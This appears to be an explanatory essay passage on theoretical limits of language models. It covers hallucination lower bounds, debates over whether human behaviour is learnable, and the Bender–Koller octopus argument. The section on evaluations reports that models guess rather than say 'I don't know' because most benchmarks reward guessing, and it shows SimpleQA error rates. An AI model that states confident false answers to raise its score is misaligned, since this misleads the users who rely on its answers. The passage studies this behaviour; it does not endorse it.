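Another argument does estimate how often a model will hallucinate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved the original version, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to prompts and to models that can say "I don't know".

Suppose that each of N training examples pairs a question, such as when a certain person was born, with either the right answer or "I don't know". None of the examples contains an error. The answers are arbitrary, so one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

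err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are false when questions come up as often as they do in the source of the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. To calculate it, we take all the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. If these make up 70% of what the model produces but 60% of what the source of the training data produces, δ is 0.1.

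For example, suppose that 200 million of a billion training examples give a birthday that appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 0.2, and the next two terms are each about 0.005, so a perfectly calibrated model, with δ = 0, must give a false birthday in at least 19% of its responses. The bound is useful only for large datasets. With 10,000 examples and the same singleton rate, the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound is negative.

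By the Good–Turing rule, the share of people mentioned once indicates that about 20% of further examples from the same source would give a birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated model has to state unfamiliar birthdays about as often as its source does, but it can only guess the dates, and 364 guesses out of 365 are wrong. The people it gets wrong are not necessarily the ones mentioned once.

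The bound already assumes error-free data, so removing errors can't lower it. Repeating facts that appear only once would lower it. If every birthday appeared at least twice, the singleton rate would be zero and the bound would no longer imply any hallucinations.

Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts it has seen several times, or about arithmetic, where it can learn a rule. One of their examples is scholarly references, most of which should appear more than once because authors, universities and indexes all list the same papers. The fabricated references in the experiment by Smith and colleagues therefore probably need another explanation, such as the model's limited capacity.

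The 2025 paper derives the bound from a more general result. A model that never produces false statements has, in effect, solved the problem of telling them from true ones, so a model can't be much better at avoiding false statements than at identifying them. The result also covers errors caused by a poor architecture. Trigram models, an older design, choose each word using only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model can't determine whether to continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half of the time, however much text it was trained on. This limit comes from the trigram method, and a model that uses more of the preceding text doesn't have it.

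### Why a model can escape the bound

Suppose a model gives a birthday when it knows it and otherwise says "I don't know". It makes no errors, so err is zero. But its source states birthdays in about 20% of cases where the model says "I don't know", so δ is about 0.2. The inequality still holds, because it only requires err + δ to be at least 0.19. Such a model is miscalibrated in this technical sense because it doesn't match how often people state facts that it doesn't know.

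Pretraining tends to push δ towards zero, because if a model gave its more probable responses too much probability in total, reducing those probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss. Post-training can undo this. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

The bound therefore applies to pretraining alone, when the data contains many arbitrary facts that appear only once. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no post-training. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it still can't supply the missing birthdays, because they aren't in the dataset.

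Even if models can abstain, they often guess, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests that developers try to do well on. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, so on such tests guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, the factual test.

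| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scores higher if only right answers count. If each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −51 per 100 questions, and the newer model scores −4. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is greater than t. With a penalty of 9 points, for example, that chance must be above 90%.

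A search engine doesn't remove this incentive, because a model can still gain by guessing when its search finds nothing.

"Hallucination" also has an unusual meaning in the theory behind the bound. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a statement counts as a fact in Kalai and Vempala's framework if the source of the training documents could have produced it, whether or not it is true. If that source is Wikipedia, anything absent from Wikipedia is a hallucination, including a correct new theorem. This definition makes little difference for birthdays, which a model can't work out, but it means the bound can't prove that a model is unable to discover anything new.

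### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much broader claim, that learning to behave like a human from examples of human behaviour is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast that large cases are out of reach, even though a solution exists in principle.

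In one thought experiment, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a human might do in it. Her data contains no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She must find a program of limited size that chooses appropriate behaviour slightly more often than chance. If two out of eight possible behaviours are appropriate, for example, the program must be right slightly more than 25% of the time. The margin over chance may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of the length of their descriptions. She doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

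The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Shuichi Hirahara about another problem. That problem starts with example inputs, each with an answer of 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a small, fast program can predict every answer or no program of that size can do noticeably better than random guessing. Hirahara proved that deciding which is true is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

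Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it Hirahara's examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did better than chance, a perfect program must exist. If it repeatedly failed, there is almost certainly no perfect program. Her method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Most researchers believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

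Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from humans in a vast number of situations. They extend the conclusion to large parts of cognition, such as language and reasoning.

However, Hirahara's examples have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, notes that the informal argument concerns human behaviour, while the proof needs a method that can learn from any examples a fast program could generate. These might include the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. A method that learns human behaviour well could still fail on such examples, and then it wouldn't solve Hirahara's problem.

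Guerzhoy shows that if the proof were sound, learning to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, would also be intractable, because replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" leaves the mathematics unchanged. The same would be true of learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Neural networks have been able to recognise the objects in ImageNet since 2012.

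Networks succeed on photographs partly because their design gives them an inductive bias, a preference for certain patterns, that suits photographs. An impossibility proof about human behaviour would have to describe the patterns in that behaviour and show that no inductive bias suits them.

One possible repair is to look for human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt messages by hand, and nobody could learn to predict the results without the secret key. But Guerzhoy points out that failing to guess a hidden key isn't a natural or interesting limit, and that prediction may become easier if the data includes people's intermediate steps.

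Writing is also human behaviour, and models can learn to predict it better than chance. The 2022 loss formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.93 nats. At that loss, a model that sampled tokens from its own probabilities would match the writer's next token at least 14% of the time, while a random choice from tens of thousands of tokens would almost never match. This suggests that human writing is much more regular than the worst cases in the proof, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex.

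Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, no fast method can learn everything that a fast program can generate. They have not shown that this limit applies to human behaviour. Guerzhoy has not shown that human behaviour is learnable either, and does not claim to.

### The octopus and the bear

Even a model that imitated human writing perfectly might not understand it. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means.

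"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how one of them will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. Small talk goes well until the other islander, chased by a bear, asks how to use some sticks for defence. The octopus has no useful advice because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

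Bender and Koller's two main premises are that text contains only linguistic form, such as letters and words, and that meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker is trying to communicate. They conclude that no amount of text can teach this relation, since form alone doesn't reveal it.

The example combines a claim about meaning with a claim about behaviour, and the claim about meaning can be true without limiting what a model can say. A model might never learn from text alone which side of the body "left" refers to, but it could still correctly say that someone facing north has west on their left, because that follows from how people use the words together.

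The claim about behaviour is much weaker. The octopus fails partly because it has overheard only two people, who may never have discussed bears. A language model's training text contains many descriptions of bears, sticks and people defending themselves.

When GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals", Bender and Koller also argued that no model trained purely on text could do this kind of problem. Later experiments contradict that. One of Krestnikov's models, for example, solved about half of a set of new mathematics problems after training only on text.

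Guerzhoy objects that whether a machine can learn to predict physical events depends on how regular our universe is and on the machine's inductive biases. Guerzhoy sees relevant evidence in the history of physics. If a few simple laws explain many observations, a learner that prefers simple explanations might recover those laws from written descriptions, and no definition of meaning can settle whether it would.

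If Bender and Koller are right about meaning, the limit they found comes from the training data, though more text of the same kind can't remove it. They accept that a system could learn meaning from data that connects language to the world, such as text paired with images. Zahavy's proposal to train models in simulated worlds is a similar remedy for a similar worry.
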